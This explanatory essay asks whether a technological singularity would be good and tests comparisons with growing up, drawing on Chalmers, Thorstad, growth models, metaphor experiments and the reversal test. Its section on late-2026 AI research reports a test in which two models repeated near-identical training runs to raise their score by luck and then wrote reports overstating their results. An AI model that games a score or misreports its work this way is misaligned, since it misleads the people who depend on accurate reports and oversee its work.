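# Is a technological singularity likely to be good, and what do comparisons with growing up show?

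## What is a technological singularity, and what would make one good?

A technological singularity is a transition, usually driven by machines smarter than people, after which human affairs are different in kind. Nobody has lived through one, so people who wonder whether it would be good tend to reason from familiar changes, such as a child growing up and being glad of it, a teenager getting the car keys before having the judgement to drive safely, or children carrying on after their parents die. How much these comparisons prove depends on what people expect to happen at a singularity and what they mean by "good", and neither "singularity" nor "good" has a settled meaning.

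### Three uses of the word

Discussions of the technological singularity usually start with a conversation that the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled in a 1958 tribute to his colleague John von Neumann. The conversation was about how technology was advancing faster and faster, so that history seemed to be nearing a singularity "beyond which human affairs, as we know them, could not continue". Ulam's remark did not mention intelligent machines.

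In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. The result would be an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in machine intelligence in which each generation of machines designs the next. Good called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Later writers often drop that condition from the quotation. The usual word today for such a machine is superintelligence, meaning an intellect that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field.

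The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge combined the two ideas in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), which compared the arrival of superhuman intelligence to the rise of human life on Earth. Vinge said he would be surprised if such intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He was most struck by how little anyone could say about what would follow. Science fiction writers, whose job was to imagine the future in detail, had begun to feel "an opaque wall" across the future.

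The word "singularity" now covers three claims, which Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, credits the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky with distinguishing. The accelerating-change view, which people link with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, is that technology improves faster and faster. Good's claim concerns an intelligence explosion, and Vinge's concerns a limit to prediction. One of these claims can be true without another. Technology could speed up for another century with humans doing all the inventing. An intelligence explosion could have a fairly predictable outcome if its makers had set the machines' goals beforehand. And a nuclear war could make the future unpredictable without any increase in intelligence.

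The limit to prediction matters most for comparisons with growing up, because an analogy is also a model built on the past. If every such model fails at the singularity, analogy should be no better than theory at showing whether life afterwards will be good, and anyone who holds this view strictly has no basis for predicting either paradise or ruin. Vinge did not hold it that strictly. He turned to analogies for the months after the event, writing that he had "only analogies to point to", and the same essay discusses human extinction and what it might be like to live among benevolent gods.

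Chalmers uses "singularity" for the intelligence explosion, and most of the careful argument is about that. The term also has a mathematical sense, in which some quantity reaches infinity at a finite date. Yudkowsky illustrated this in 1996. If computing speed doubles with every two years of research, and the researchers are themselves computers, the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one because the researchers now think twice as fast, the next takes six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would be complete after four years. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field literally expects this. Modellers expect the formula to stop fitting before the date when it reaches infinity, and care about how much growth happens before it does.

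### The argument for an explosion, and the main objection

Chalmers turned Good's reasoning into numbered premises so that a doubter would have to say which one fails. In his argument, "AI" means a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" means one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" means one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

1. There will be AI within centuries.
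2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ within decades of it.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ within decades of that.
4. Therefore there will be AI++.

Every line of the argument includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their ability to build other intelligent systems, such as a war, an energy shortage, or a decision not to go ahead. Chalmers thinks such a decision is the most likely of these.

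For the first premise he points out that blind evolution managed to produce human intelligence, and that the brain looks like a machine which engineers could eventually copy. For the step to AI+, he argues that we will probably build AI by some method that improves with further work, as programming and machine learning do. (Ordinary reproduction, the current way of making human-level intelligence, does not.)

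The argument depends most on the step from AI+ to AI++. This step requires what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. For example, if the thesis holds and each generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, the 49th is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the machine that began the series. If the gains instead halve each time, to 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent and so on, the series levels off about 21 per cent above its starting point.

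In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers reports a parody that makes the same point. A teacher in an audience at Berkeley proposed a "superteacher", better than any existing teacher at every part of teaching. Training teachers is part of teaching, so a superteacher could train still better teachers, and a teaching explosion would follow, which nobody expects. This argument has the same form as Good's, so the form can't be what makes Good's persuasive. If the two cases differ, it must be because gains in designing machines keep producing further gains, while gains in teaching taper off.

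The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, thinks they will peter out too, or at least that nobody has given good reason to expect otherwise. He grants that machines may approach human intelligence but doubts that rapid growth would continue, because research gets harder as the easy discoveries are used up, like fishing in a pond without putting the fish back. In the 1950s a billion dollars of drug research yielded more than forty approved drugs, and in the 2000s fewer than one. Computer chips kept doubling in capacity between 1971 and 2014 only because the industry added labour and money as the productivity of its research fell eighteen-fold. A period of fast growth is also weak evidence that the growth will continue. In 1960 a well-known model fitted to the growth of world population implied an infinite population by 2026.

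Against this, Chalmers had offered the example of Alan Turing, who was not very different from an average person, yet designed a computer while the average person designed nothing of importance. In an earlier draft, Thorstad (2022) replied that this is a single case from the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries had yet to be made. He added that discoveries get harder to make because the easy ones run out, so replacing human researchers with artificial ones does not remove the problem. This seems right as a criticism of the Turing example, which is too weak to support Chalmers's claim, though better evidence may exist.

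Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025), in *Rebooting the singularity*, say that it does. They also defend a weaker version of the hypothesis, which they consider nearly as worrying for safety and a good deal easier to support. But their bolder claim is that strong growth can survive even though ideas get harder to find. Ord sets out the algebra behind models of this kind. Let $A$ be the efficiency with which AI systems use computing power, and $C$ the amount of computing power, so that the AI workforce is $CA$. Then the rate of improvement is

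$$\dot{A} = \delta\,(CA)^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

Here $\delta$ is a constant, $\lambda$ allows for researchers duplicating each other's work, and $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Collecting the powers of $A$ gives an exponent of $1+\lambda-\beta$. An exponent of one gives ordinary exponential growth, and anything higher gives growth that goes to infinity at a finite date. So $\beta$ can be well above zero, as Thorstad says, and growth still explodes if $\lambda$ is larger. Each improvement makes the next one harder to find, but it also enlarges the research workforce. Better chips never enlarged the chip industry's workforce this way, so the industry had to keep hiring researchers.

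*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) concludes that returns to software research may be high enough for $\lambda$ to exceed $\beta$, but that the evidence does not settle the question. It relies on the most detailed study of these returns, by Ege Erdil and colleagues. It is also unclear what counts as a workforce. When the reply to Thorstad appeared on an online forum, a reader objected that a thousand copies of one gifted engineer would share all her blind spots. The reply's author answered that a company hiring a thousand humans soon runs out of gifted ones. Both points have some merit, and no experiment has yet shown which effect is larger.

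Ord adds that the formula leaves out the time needed to train, test and deploy each new system. Growth can reach infinity at a finite date only if that time shrinks towards zero, which he thinks very unlikely. He finds it more plausible that growth would speed up as machines take over from human researchers, settle into a fast but steady exponential, and then flatten as it nears some ceiling. Ruling out infinite growth changes little about whether the outcome would be good. Growth would still fundamentally change human affairs if the ceiling were far above human ability, though it might not if the ceiling were just above the best humans.

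### Where matters stand in late 2026

In the model of *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), research capacity can grow only as fast as the slower of two processes: the rise in AI efficiency and the fall in the share of research tasks that only humans can do. Even if AI is superb at nine out of ten research tasks, the need for people to do the tenth can still limit progress.

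AI systems now do a great deal of research work. In autumn 2026 the newsletter Telling the Future, asking whether the singularity is close, pointed out that an internal OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. It also said that Anthropic's models wrote 80 per cent of the company's new code in May. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) lists several parts of AI research that AI can already do, including its software engineering, making datasets, and open-ended tinkering to raise a score on a fixed measure.

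AI cannot yet reliably carry out a whole research project. Owen and Bye, writing for the research group Epoch AI, gave two leading models 3,000 hours of processor time each and asked them to invent a new technique for the later stages of training an AI. They compared the results with a recent human invention, unknown to either model, in which an AI learns from its own earlier mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, after the testers allowed for its slower training. Anthropic's Fable 5 achieved no real gain. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs to get a better score by luck, then wrote reports that overstated their results. Newer models still did not match the human method, even though their training data probably included the paper describing it. So models have trouble carrying out ideas as well as having them. The test covered only one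 task and one invention, and Owen and Bye stress that models a year older would have done far worse.

Other tests have had similar results. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay from the summer of 2026, is based on two case studies in which agents worked on the central question of an unpublished paper and the paper's own authors graded the result. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both pieces of research. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee. According to the forecasting firm FutureSearch (2026), Google's documentation for its Gemini 4 Argon model lists both of the company's warning thresholds for automated AI research as not reached. The loop Good described still depends on people, though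 they do less and less of the work in it.

### Good for whom, and compared with what?

Suppose the loop does close. Nothing yet follows about whether that would be good. Chalmers makes the point in terms of abilities. People care about a singularity because they care about particular things that might grow with machine intelligence, such as the capacity to do science, to make weapons or to be happy, and each of these might or might not grow along with it. He finds the link more plausible for science than for happiness. (Whether greater intelligence brings better values is a separate dispute.)

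Chalmers distinguishes two kinds of value for judging a singularity and doesn't choose between them. Agent-relative value is how good the new world would be for a particular person and those they care about, while agent-neutral value is how good it is that such a world exists. The two often agree. Ending disease and poverty would be good by either standard, and destroying all sentient life would be bad. They differ over the replacement of humans by machines, which Chalmers says would plausibly be bad from our own point of view but arguably good from a neutral one, at least for someone who thinks the value of a life depends on its intelligence and complexity. He adds that we are unsure about the values as well as the facts, so better forecasting alone would not settle the question.

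"Me and those I care about" can mean anything from a family to a species. Splitting it makes comparisons with growing up easier to judge and gives three standards.

A singularity can be good for people now alive, improving the health, freedom and happiness of about eight billion people. By this standard, the year 2300 matters only to the extent that they live to see it or care about it now. A singularity can also be good for humanity as a group, which outlasts its members as a family does. A change that ruins many people could still be good for the group, but a change that ends the group could not. Finally, a singularity can be good impartially, counting the welfare of every mind equally, whether human, animal or machine.

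A cure for cancer passes all three tests. A fifty-year delay to make the machines safer might not, because it could be excellent for humanity and still leave many people now alive to die before the cure arrives.

Judgements also differ over whether to assess the transition or the state that follows it. Chalmers suggests that living through an intelligence explosion could itself be bad, with constant competition and instability and a feeling that one's own intellectual work had become pointless. Ord worries that a faster loop would speed up the creation of dangers more than the work of containing them. Both concerns matter greatly if we judge by the interests of people now alive, since the transition may fill much of their remaining lives. On the impartial standard, a few dreadful decades matter little compared with a good state that lasts a million years, unless they prevent that state from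 coming about.

A "good" singularity sometimes means only one that avoids an existential catastrophe, which is human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. A future could meet that standard and still be rather poor. Chalmers lists four places people might have in a world of superintelligent machines: extinction, isolation from the machines, inferiority to them, or integration, in which people become superintelligent themselves. Under inferiority, people survive, perhaps in comfort, but he thinks it would greatly diminish the significance of their lives. Vinge compared it to the ways humans treat animals. Showing that we will probably survive therefore doesn't show that things will go well, and optimists about the singularity often move from the first claim to the second without noticing. Chalmers prefers integration, though it raises the question of whether what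 survives is still us.

### A worked case

Suppose superintelligent machines cure the diseases of everyone now alive. People live long, contented lives, but few want children, and the last human dies peacefully in 2200. By then there are a trillion machine minds, all conscious and all happier than most humans ever were.

This outcome is very good for people now alive, who get more years and better ones. Their main loss is in what they wanted beyond their own lives, since many of them hoped for great-grandchildren, or hoped that humans would still be around to read their books. If the machines instead killed everybody in a week and then built exactly the same trillion happy minds, the outcome would be about as bad as possible for people now alive, although the world of 2200 would be the same in both cases.

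If we judge the result by what happens to humanity as a continuing group, it is bad in either version, because the group has ended, even if gently. To avoid this conclusion, we would have to count the machines as members of the group, heirs in everything but biology, as defenders of the successor view propose. Their case is easier to make if the machines began as copies of human brains than if engineers built them from scratch.

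From an impartial view, the gentle version looks very good. So does the violent one if we simply add up welfare, because a trillion happy lives outweigh eight billion deaths. Many people will take that as a reason to distrust adding up welfare, and an impartial judge can consistently hold that mass killing is wrong whatever it leads to. A world with the same trillion machine minds and a thriving human population would be better than even the gentle version, so human extinction is better from an impartial view only if the machines' happiness somehow requires it.

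The machines have to actually be happy. If they only behave as happy people would and feel nothing, they add nothing to the total, and the impartial judge sees a world in which human welfare ended in 2200 and no machine welfare replaced it.

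## How does the picture of a child growing up shape the judgement?

People use the idea that "humanity is growing up" to make at least five different claims, and they disagree about who the child is. For the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, the child is a person who might outgrow present human limits. For the astronomer Carl Sagan and for Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, the child is a whole civilisation in its teens. The roboticist Hans Moravec called intelligent machines our "mind children". Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, reverses the roles and hopes that AI will care for us as a mother cares for her baby. The economist Robin Hanson writes about an economy that has grown in sudden leaps and may leap again, with no child in the picture.

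| Who or what is the child? | What does adulthood stand for? | What do people want the comparison to prove? | Who uses it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person alive today | Becoming posthuman, which means having at least one capacity far beyond any present human's | A radical change can be good for the person who goes through it | Bostrom and Ord |
| A civilisation | Judgement that has caught up with power | The danger is a stage, and a civilisation that survives it may be much safer | Sagan, Amodei |
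| AI | Independence from its makers, and perhaps taking their place | Machines that outlast us could be our heirs | Moravec |
| Human beings, with AI as their guardian | Often nothing, since the children stay in care | Weak beings can be safe with a far more intelligent one that cares about them | Hinton |
| The economy | A much faster rate of growth | Growth has sped up suddenly before, so it could do so again | Hanson |

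Evidence for one of these arguments gives little support to the others. Most adults are glad they grew up, which is some reason to think a person could be glad to become posthuman. But if AI is the child, we are the parents, and how adults feel about growing up is no reason to think parents are glad when their children replace them. The arguments also use different standards of "good". Bostrom and Ord's concerns what is good for the person who changes, Sagan's concerns what is good for humanity as a group, and Moravec's is easiest to accept from an impartial view.

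### Lessing, Kant and the bomb

The comparison predates computers. In *The Education of the Human Race* (1780), the German writer Gotthold Ephraim Lessing compared God's revelation to a child's schooling. He described the Old Testament as a primer for a people who could grasp only immediate rewards and punishments. Keeping children on a primer after they have outgrown it harms them, so a better book, the New Testament, followed. Lessing expected a time when people would do right because it is right, with no promise of reward. He could be confident that humanity would mature because he saw God as its teacher.

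Immanuel Kant's essay *An Answer to the Question: What Is Enlightenment?* (1784), which has no such teacher, defines enlightenment as people's escape from an immaturity they have brought on themselves. Kant's word for immaturity, *Unmündigkeit*, is also the legal term for being a minor. Immature people can't use their own understanding without someone else's direction, and they are to blame for this if they lack courage rather than intelligence. Kant's examples are relying on a book for understanding, a pastor for conscience and a doctor to choose one's diet. Such guardians warn people that walking alone is dangerous, but Kant thought the danger was not so great, since people would learn to walk after a few falls.

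By Kant's definition, people who let a wise machine decide everything for them would be going back to childhood, however well it decided. But his encouragement to think for ourselves only makes sense if the mistakes we make while learning are small.

In Bostrom's best-known comparison with childhood, the children have no teacher and no small mistakes to learn from. *The Doomsday Invention* (Khatchadourian, 2015), a New Yorker profile, quotes it from his book *Superintelligence*: faced with an intelligence explosion, "we humans are like small children playing with a bomb". We have little idea when it will go off, though we can hear a faint ticking. Bostrom adds in the book that a sensible child would put the bomb down and fetch an adult, but there are many children, each with a separate trigger, and no adult to fetch.

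In an interview excerpted on the blog Afflictor, Bostrom compares humanity to "an infant or a teenager" with increasingly powerful instruments, and concludes that "we need to grow up a little bit faster". The difference between an infant and a teenager matters, because parents take dangerous things away from infants but usually teach teenagers to handle them. So even people who agree that humanity is immature can disagree about whether to stop building superintelligence or learn to build it safely. Bostrom also uses growing up to argue that becoming posthuman could be wonderful, so the comparison by itself doesn't favour hope or fear.

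### How philosophers test an analogy

In an argument from analogy, the source is the familiar case and the target is the unfamiliar one. In *Models and Analogies in Science* (1963), the philosopher Mary Hesse sorted the features of the two cases into known likenesses, known differences, and features nobody has checked yet. Some features matter far more than others, so counting them is not enough. Hesse therefore also asked how the features of the source are related, especially which cause which.

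Paul Bartha developed this into two requirements in *By Parallel Reasoning* (2010). The arguer must explain how the similarities are connected to the result in the source. There must also be some reason to think the same connection could hold in the target, and no known difference that would break it.

*Analogy bank for AI safety* gives a simple example. Cigarettes might do more harm than good, and governments regulate them. AI might also do more harm than good, so governments should regulate it too. Cigarettes and AI have almost nothing else in common, but this hardly matters, because the one thing they share is the reason for regulating cigarettes. (Whether AI really might do more harm than good is a separate question.)

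An analogy from 1785 is weaker. The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid noted that the other planets circle the sun as the Earth does, get their light from it and obey the same law of gravitation. He thought it not unreasonable to conclude that they might also have inhabitants. These several similarities are real, and Jupiter has all of them, but they are a small part of what makes the Earth habitable.

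One simple argument compares humanity to a growing child. Children gain strength and knowledge, and most of them become competent adults. Humanity is gaining strength and knowledge too, so by this argument it will probably become something like a competent adult.

Humanity is like a child in that both can do more each decade than the last, both learn from mistakes, and neither can picture the next stage in much detail. They also differ in many ways, and the important differences concern why most children turn out competent. Children inherit a pattern of development that worked for their ancestors. People who have already grown up keep them away from cars and guns, then give them power in stages. Most childhood mistakes also leave the child alive to learn from them. These things matter more than getting stronger and learning more facts. Without them, a child who grew stronger and better informed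 every year would be in great danger and would endanger others.

The argument therefore fails Bartha's first requirement, because the similarities do not produce the result. If we replace them with the real causes, the argument fails the second requirement, because humanity has inherited no pattern for building superintelligence, has no elders who have done it before, and could make mistakes it cannot undo.

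The conclusion could still be true. Engineers might test each system thoroughly before building a stronger one, or governments might allow machines more power only in stages, as parents do with teenagers. These precautions would then be the grounds for optimism, and we could examine them without comparing machines to children.

The bomb comparison does better on this test. Bostrom picks out great power and poor understanding, the same features that make a child with a bomb dangerous. But the comparison assumes that the bomb exists, so it is no reply to Thorstad and other critics, who doubt that AI research will lead to an intelligence explosion at all.

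### Do metaphors change what people think?

A bad analogy can do harm when people reason from it, and the best-known evidence that they do comes from experiments about crime. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, had 485 students read a short report on rising crime in the fictional city of Addison. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half that it was a virus infecting it. The crime figures were the same in both versions. When asked what the city should do, 74 per cent of the beast group favoured enforcement, such as more police or more jails, against 56 per cent of the virus group. The others favoured social reforms, such as better schools. Most students said the crime figures had influenced their answer, and only 3 per cent named the metaphor.

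In a second experiment the two reports differed by one word, and the gap was much the same, at 71 per cent against 54. The gap disappeared when people wrote down a synonym for "beast" or "virus" and then read a report without the metaphor, so the words had no effect on their own. When the metaphor came in the first sentence, 40 per cent of the beast group chose to find out more about the police or the prisons, compared with 22 per cent of the virus group. When it came in the last sentence, it made no difference. Thibodeau and Boroditsky infer that an early metaphor gives people a structure for the facts that follow. Their next set of experiments, *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, found an effect even in people who could not remember the metaphor.

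Other researchers had trouble finding the effect. Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, ran four experiments, one in Dutch and three in English, and added a version that called crime a "problem". They counted how many of each person's two favourite measures were enforcement rather than reform, which gave a score from 0 to 2. In the largest experiment, with 1,026 people, the average was 1.05 for the beast, 1.09 for the virus and 1.10 for the problem, so the metaphors made no meaningful difference. In their second experiment, the average rose from 0.75 before people read about crime to 1.15 afterwards, and the wording made no significant difference to the rise.

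Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that people's view of one of the five answers, neighbourhood watch schemes, had changed. People rated these schemes as closer to enforcement in 2011 but closer to reform by 2014. After Thibodeau and Boroditsky recoded that answer, readers of the beast metaphor in the largest of the four experiments were about five percentage points more likely to choose enforcement. Under the old coding, the same data pooled with a new sample had shown an effect in the opposite direction. This finding is not very robust if its direction depends on how researchers classify one answer.

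Their second new experiment is better evidence, because it left out the disputed answer and offered a choice between police patrols and education. In the beast group, 61 per cent chose patrols, compared with 53 per cent in the virus group. On a common scale where 0.1 counts as a small effect, that difference measures 0.09, compared with about 0.18 in the first experiment of 2011. The 2011 paper also reported that the metaphor made more difference than being a Democrat or a Republican, but in the new experiment the two parties were 22 points apart, nearly three times the gap between the metaphors.

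A German test had a mixed result, though Christmann and Göhring (2016) call it a successful replication in *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*. Among the 85 of 115 participants whose answers clearly favoured either reform or enforcement, the beast group leaned further towards enforcement. When Christmann and Göhring included the mixed answers, as the original study had, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

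The effect is probably real, but it is small and easily disappears. The experiments also tested metaphors of beasts and viruses, not of growing up. Someone who sees "humanity's adolescence" in the first line of an essay may well read the rest with that comparison in mind, but this will probably shift a few opinions slightly rather than convert many people.

Research on metaphors for AI itself has also found modest effects. The survey in *From tools to thieves* (2025) found that people who saw AI as a friend, a teacher or a god tended to trust it more. Demographics and use of AI explained 12 per cent of the variation in trust, and people's metaphors explained another 3 per cent. Even that 3 per cent may overstate the metaphors' influence, since people who already trust AI may be more likely to call it a friend. Experiments in FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026)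 tested definitions of AI, and 21 per cent of participants said afterwards that their understanding of it had changed. The two most effective definitions made people more aware that AI detects patterns in data, and less inclined to think of it as sentient. This matters for the child comparison, which comes more easily to someone who already thinks of AI as having a mind.

### Metaphors in law and policy

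Metaphors may matter more in law, because courts often have to decide which existing rules fit a new thing. In 2023 the legal scholar Matthijs Maas collected 55 comparisons for AI in the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*. If an American court likens a chatbot to a search engine, the company behind it may have some protection when the chatbot gets facts wrong, but the company may be liable if the court decides that the chatbot creates its own content. Lawyers have compared autonomous weapons to ordinary weapons, combatants, animals and child soldiers, and each comparison has different consequences under the laws of war.

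Comparisons can also steer research. In the early 1950s, Soviet ideologues attacked comparisons of people to machines as bourgeois pseudoscience. Soviet scientists generally came to see computers as tools to think with rather than as thinking machines, and researchers turned to managing large systems. In the 1980s, the United States spent a billion dollars on a programme to build "machines that think".

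Two of Maas's 55 comparisons for AI are related to growing up. People who call AI our "mind children" draw attention to the duties of parents and whether humanity sets a good example. People who call it our successor ask what we owe to whatever comes after us. Neither group is likely to start with safety testing, though it is an obvious first thought for anyone who calls AI a product.

These cases don't show how much the metaphors affected the outcomes, since lawyers who know what ruling they want can choose a comparison that leads to it. Maas adds that an analogy can't really be wrong, only more or less suitable for some purpose. That seems fair when the purpose is to direct attention, but someone who infers from childhood that we will be glad of the singularity is making a prediction, which can be wrong.

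### Should people stop arguing this way?

In an essay recommended by the *Analogy bank*, Matthew Barnett argues that people should largely stop relying on analogies in arguments about AI risk. Barnett doesn't object to using them to explain an idea, but thinks people mistake them for evidence and choose them to suit conclusions they already hold. One of Barnett's examples is about growing up. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra had passed on a comparison between training an AI and raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when small and still tear your face off as an adult. Barnett asks why the comparison shouldn't be with a golden retriever instead.

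A reader objected that humans have domesticated only a tiny minority of species, which makes the retriever an odder comparison than the chimpanzee. Barnett answered that developers select AI systems for good behaviour, much as breeders select dogs, and that nobody breeds chimpanzees this way. They were now discussing what makes a dog safe to live with and whether AI training does the same, which Hesse and Bartha would have asked at the start.

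Barnett expects AI systems to be born into our society, shaped by us and given largely human roles. Another reader pointed out that this sounds a lot like a description of children, and that much of its comfort comes from that resemblance. Barnett replied that the passage was openly a picture, not an argument. That is true, but the passage also shows how easily the comparison with children returns. *AI metaphor studies an overview* (2025), from the blog Making Science Public, mentions research that has found eight kinds of human-like description of AI, with advice on how to avoid them.

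Several readers doubted that anyone could do without analogies. Superintelligence doesn't exist yet, so every forecast about it has to start from something that does. Even extending current trends is a comparison, because it assumes that future systems will resemble today's in the ways that matter. There is also no method with a proven record to use instead.

Barnett allows for one rigorous use of comparison, which is to collect every relevant case, including those that don't suit the argument, and count how they turned out. This is good advice where the cases exist. We could count how many children grow up safely, because there have been billions of them, but we can't do the same for civilisations that build superintelligence, because we know of none.

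Another reader makes a more practical suggestion, that anyone who offers a comparison should also offer a plausible rival and explain why the first fits better. For growing up, the rival can simply be a different age. Anyone who calls humanity a teenager should be able to say why it isn't more like a reckless fifty-year-old, who has no more growing up to do.

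## Does growing up show that radical change can be good for the one who changes?

The most hopeful comparison with growing up concerns individuals. Becoming an adult changes nearly everything about a child, and hardly anyone thinks this is bad for the child. Perhaps an adult could also keep changing until they were as far beyond today's adults as adults are beyond children, and be just as glad of it afterwards.

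Bostrom and Ord (2006) made this comparison in *The Reversal Test* while defending a more modest change, a safe and affordable way to make people more intelligent. They suspected that many objections to it came from status quo bias, an irrational preference for an option because it keeps things as they are.

### The reversal test

In one of their examples of the bias, researchers asked two groups of electricity customers in California to choose among six combinations of price and reliability. In the group with very reliable electricity, 60.2 per cent preferred what they had, and only 5.7 per cent preferred the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. In the other group, 58.3 per cent preferred their own unreliable service, and only 5.8 per cent chose the reliable one.

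The reversal test is a way to detect this bias. Suppose someone thinks that changing a parameter in one direction, such as raising average intelligence, would have bad consequences overall. If they think changing it in the opposite direction would also be bad overall, they need to explain why no change to this parameter could improve our position. If they can't, we have reason to suspect status quo bias.

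The reasoning behind the test is that only a few of the many possible levels of intelligence can be local optima, meaning levels from which a small change in either direction makes things worse, so it would be a coincidence if ours were one of them. Sometimes such a coincidence has a good explanation, as when evolution has probably given humans hearts of about the right size for their bodies. There can also be a good reason to keep things as they are even if they aren't optimal. The United States, for example, keeps its old units of measurement because switching to metric would cost so much. Bostrom and Ord think neither reply works for intelligence, because modern life rewards abstract thought far more than life on the savanna did, and society would go through the difficulty of adjusting only once but keep the benefits.

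They also offer a Double Reversal Test. Suppose a poison that nobody can remove gets into the water supply and will give everyone mild brain damage. Scientists have a gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to make up for it, and surely people should take it. Years later the poison is about to disappear, which will make everyone more intelligent than people were before the poisoning. Hardly anyone would want to add more poison to prevent this. But the result is the same as if people had taken the therapy without any poison, so anyone who welcomes this result has a strong reason to welcome enhancement too.

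Clarke (2016) argues that the reversal test is useful in fewer situations than Bostrom and Ord recognise, and that they overlooked one way of meeting its burden of proof. Bostrom and Ord mention another important limit in a footnote, which is that the test gives a less definite verdict on very large changes. Someone who opposes both a tiny rise and a tiny fall in intelligence must believe that we are almost exactly at a peak. Someone who opposes both doubling and halving it need only believe that a peak lies somewhere in between, which is much less of a coincidence. So a person can welcome a slightly better memory but refuse to become posthuman without showing any sign of bias.

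Bostrom and Ord bring up childhood where their test is weakest. They accept that a very large enhancement might turn someone into a different person, and that this might be bad for the original person. But children's minds also change profoundly as they mature, and we don't think growing up is bad for them. It might likewise be good for adults to keep growing intellectually, even if they eventually became rather different kinds of people.

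### The argument step by step

Written out as premises, the argument is roughly this:

1. Growing up transforms a person's abilities, tastes and values.
2. It is usually good for the person who does it.
3. Becoming posthuman would differ from growing up only in degree.
4. Therefore becoming posthuman could be good for the person who does it.

Bostrom's *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (2008) gives the fullest defence of the conclusion. He lists three capacities and counts a person as posthuman if technology raises any one of them far enough. Healthspan is the capacity to stay healthy, active and productive. Cognition covers memory, reasoning and attention, and special abilities such as understanding music or humour. Emotion is the capacity to enjoy life and respond fittingly to events and other people.

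His claim is weaker than his title suggests. He argues that for most people now alive, there is some posthuman way of living that could be good for them to grow into. He accepts that other posthuman lives would be wretched, and he sets aside whether the change is feasible, what it would cost, how risky it is and how it would affect society. So even if he is right, his argument doesn't show how likely we are to reach one of the good posthuman lives.

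Much of Bostrom's evidence is about what people already want. In one survey, only 27 per cent said they would like to live to 100 or more. But when the survey asked whether living that long would be worth a careful diet, regular exercise, and no smoking, alcohol or stress, 64 per cent said yes. Bostrom takes this as a sign that people's stated wishes about lifespan are unreliable, and he puts more trust in those who are already old. In a study of 414 hospital patients aged 80 to 98, 40.8 per cent would not give up any of their remaining time for excellent health. He also thinks musically gifted people are at least as eager as everyone else to become more musical, though he admits this rests on anecdote.

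This is decent evidence that more health and more ability would be welcome at every level humans have reached so far. It is weaker evidence about levels far beyond those, because we have no reports from anyone who has reached them.

### Are adults fair judges of growing up?

The first premise is hard to deny. The second seems obvious too, but the people who say growing up was good for them are adults, who judge it by the values that growing up gave them.

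The philosopher Nicholas Agar uses the 1956 film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers* to illustrate what he calls transformative change. In the film, according to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, aliens take over sleeping humans, who keep all their memories but now have the aliens' values. If asked whether the change had been good for them, these people would presumably say yes. People could come to approve of almost any change if it also changed what they cared about.

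Adults' approval of having grown up is one of several reasons to think it was good for them. Most children look forward to growing up. Adults can still enjoy many of the things children enjoy, such as swimming and jokes, and they usually still love the people they loved as children. Their values change, but often for reasons that a child can partly follow, as when children learn why it is wrong to hit people. Adults also lose some things, such as the ability to learn a new language without an accent (Bostrom's example), but few would give up adulthood to get them back.

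So the second premise holds, but for reasons that might not apply to an enhancement. If an enhancement left people delighted with themselves but indifferent to their families, their delight would be poor evidence that it had been good for them.

### Would you still be there to enjoy it?

A change can't be good for you in the ordinary way if you don't survive it. Bostrom illustrates this with Joe Bloggs, who agrees that the composer Joseph Haydn had a better life than his own. But Bloggs might not benefit from turning into Haydn, because he would lose his memories, goals and personality.

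Bostrom replies that people could become posthuman slowly, choosing each step freely, gaining new abilities without losing old ones, and keeping their memories, many of their desires and most of their friends. If identity is defined so strictly that nobody survives even this, then nobody survives growing up either, yet growing up is not a misfortune.

The philosopher Walter Glannon argued that nobody should want to live for 200 years, because the memories and plans that connect us to our future selves could not last that long. Bostrom points out that adults don't remember being small children, and small children don't make plans that last for decades, so if Glannon were right, growing up would be undesirable for a small child.

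A person may also have commitments that a posthuman could not keep. Suppose Mr Bloggs is devoted to Mrs Bloggs, and one of the things she most wants is for him not to become posthuman. Then becoming posthuman might well be bad for him, but Bostrom thinks he is a special case. Most of our projects would go better with more time and ability, and most of our relationships could continue.

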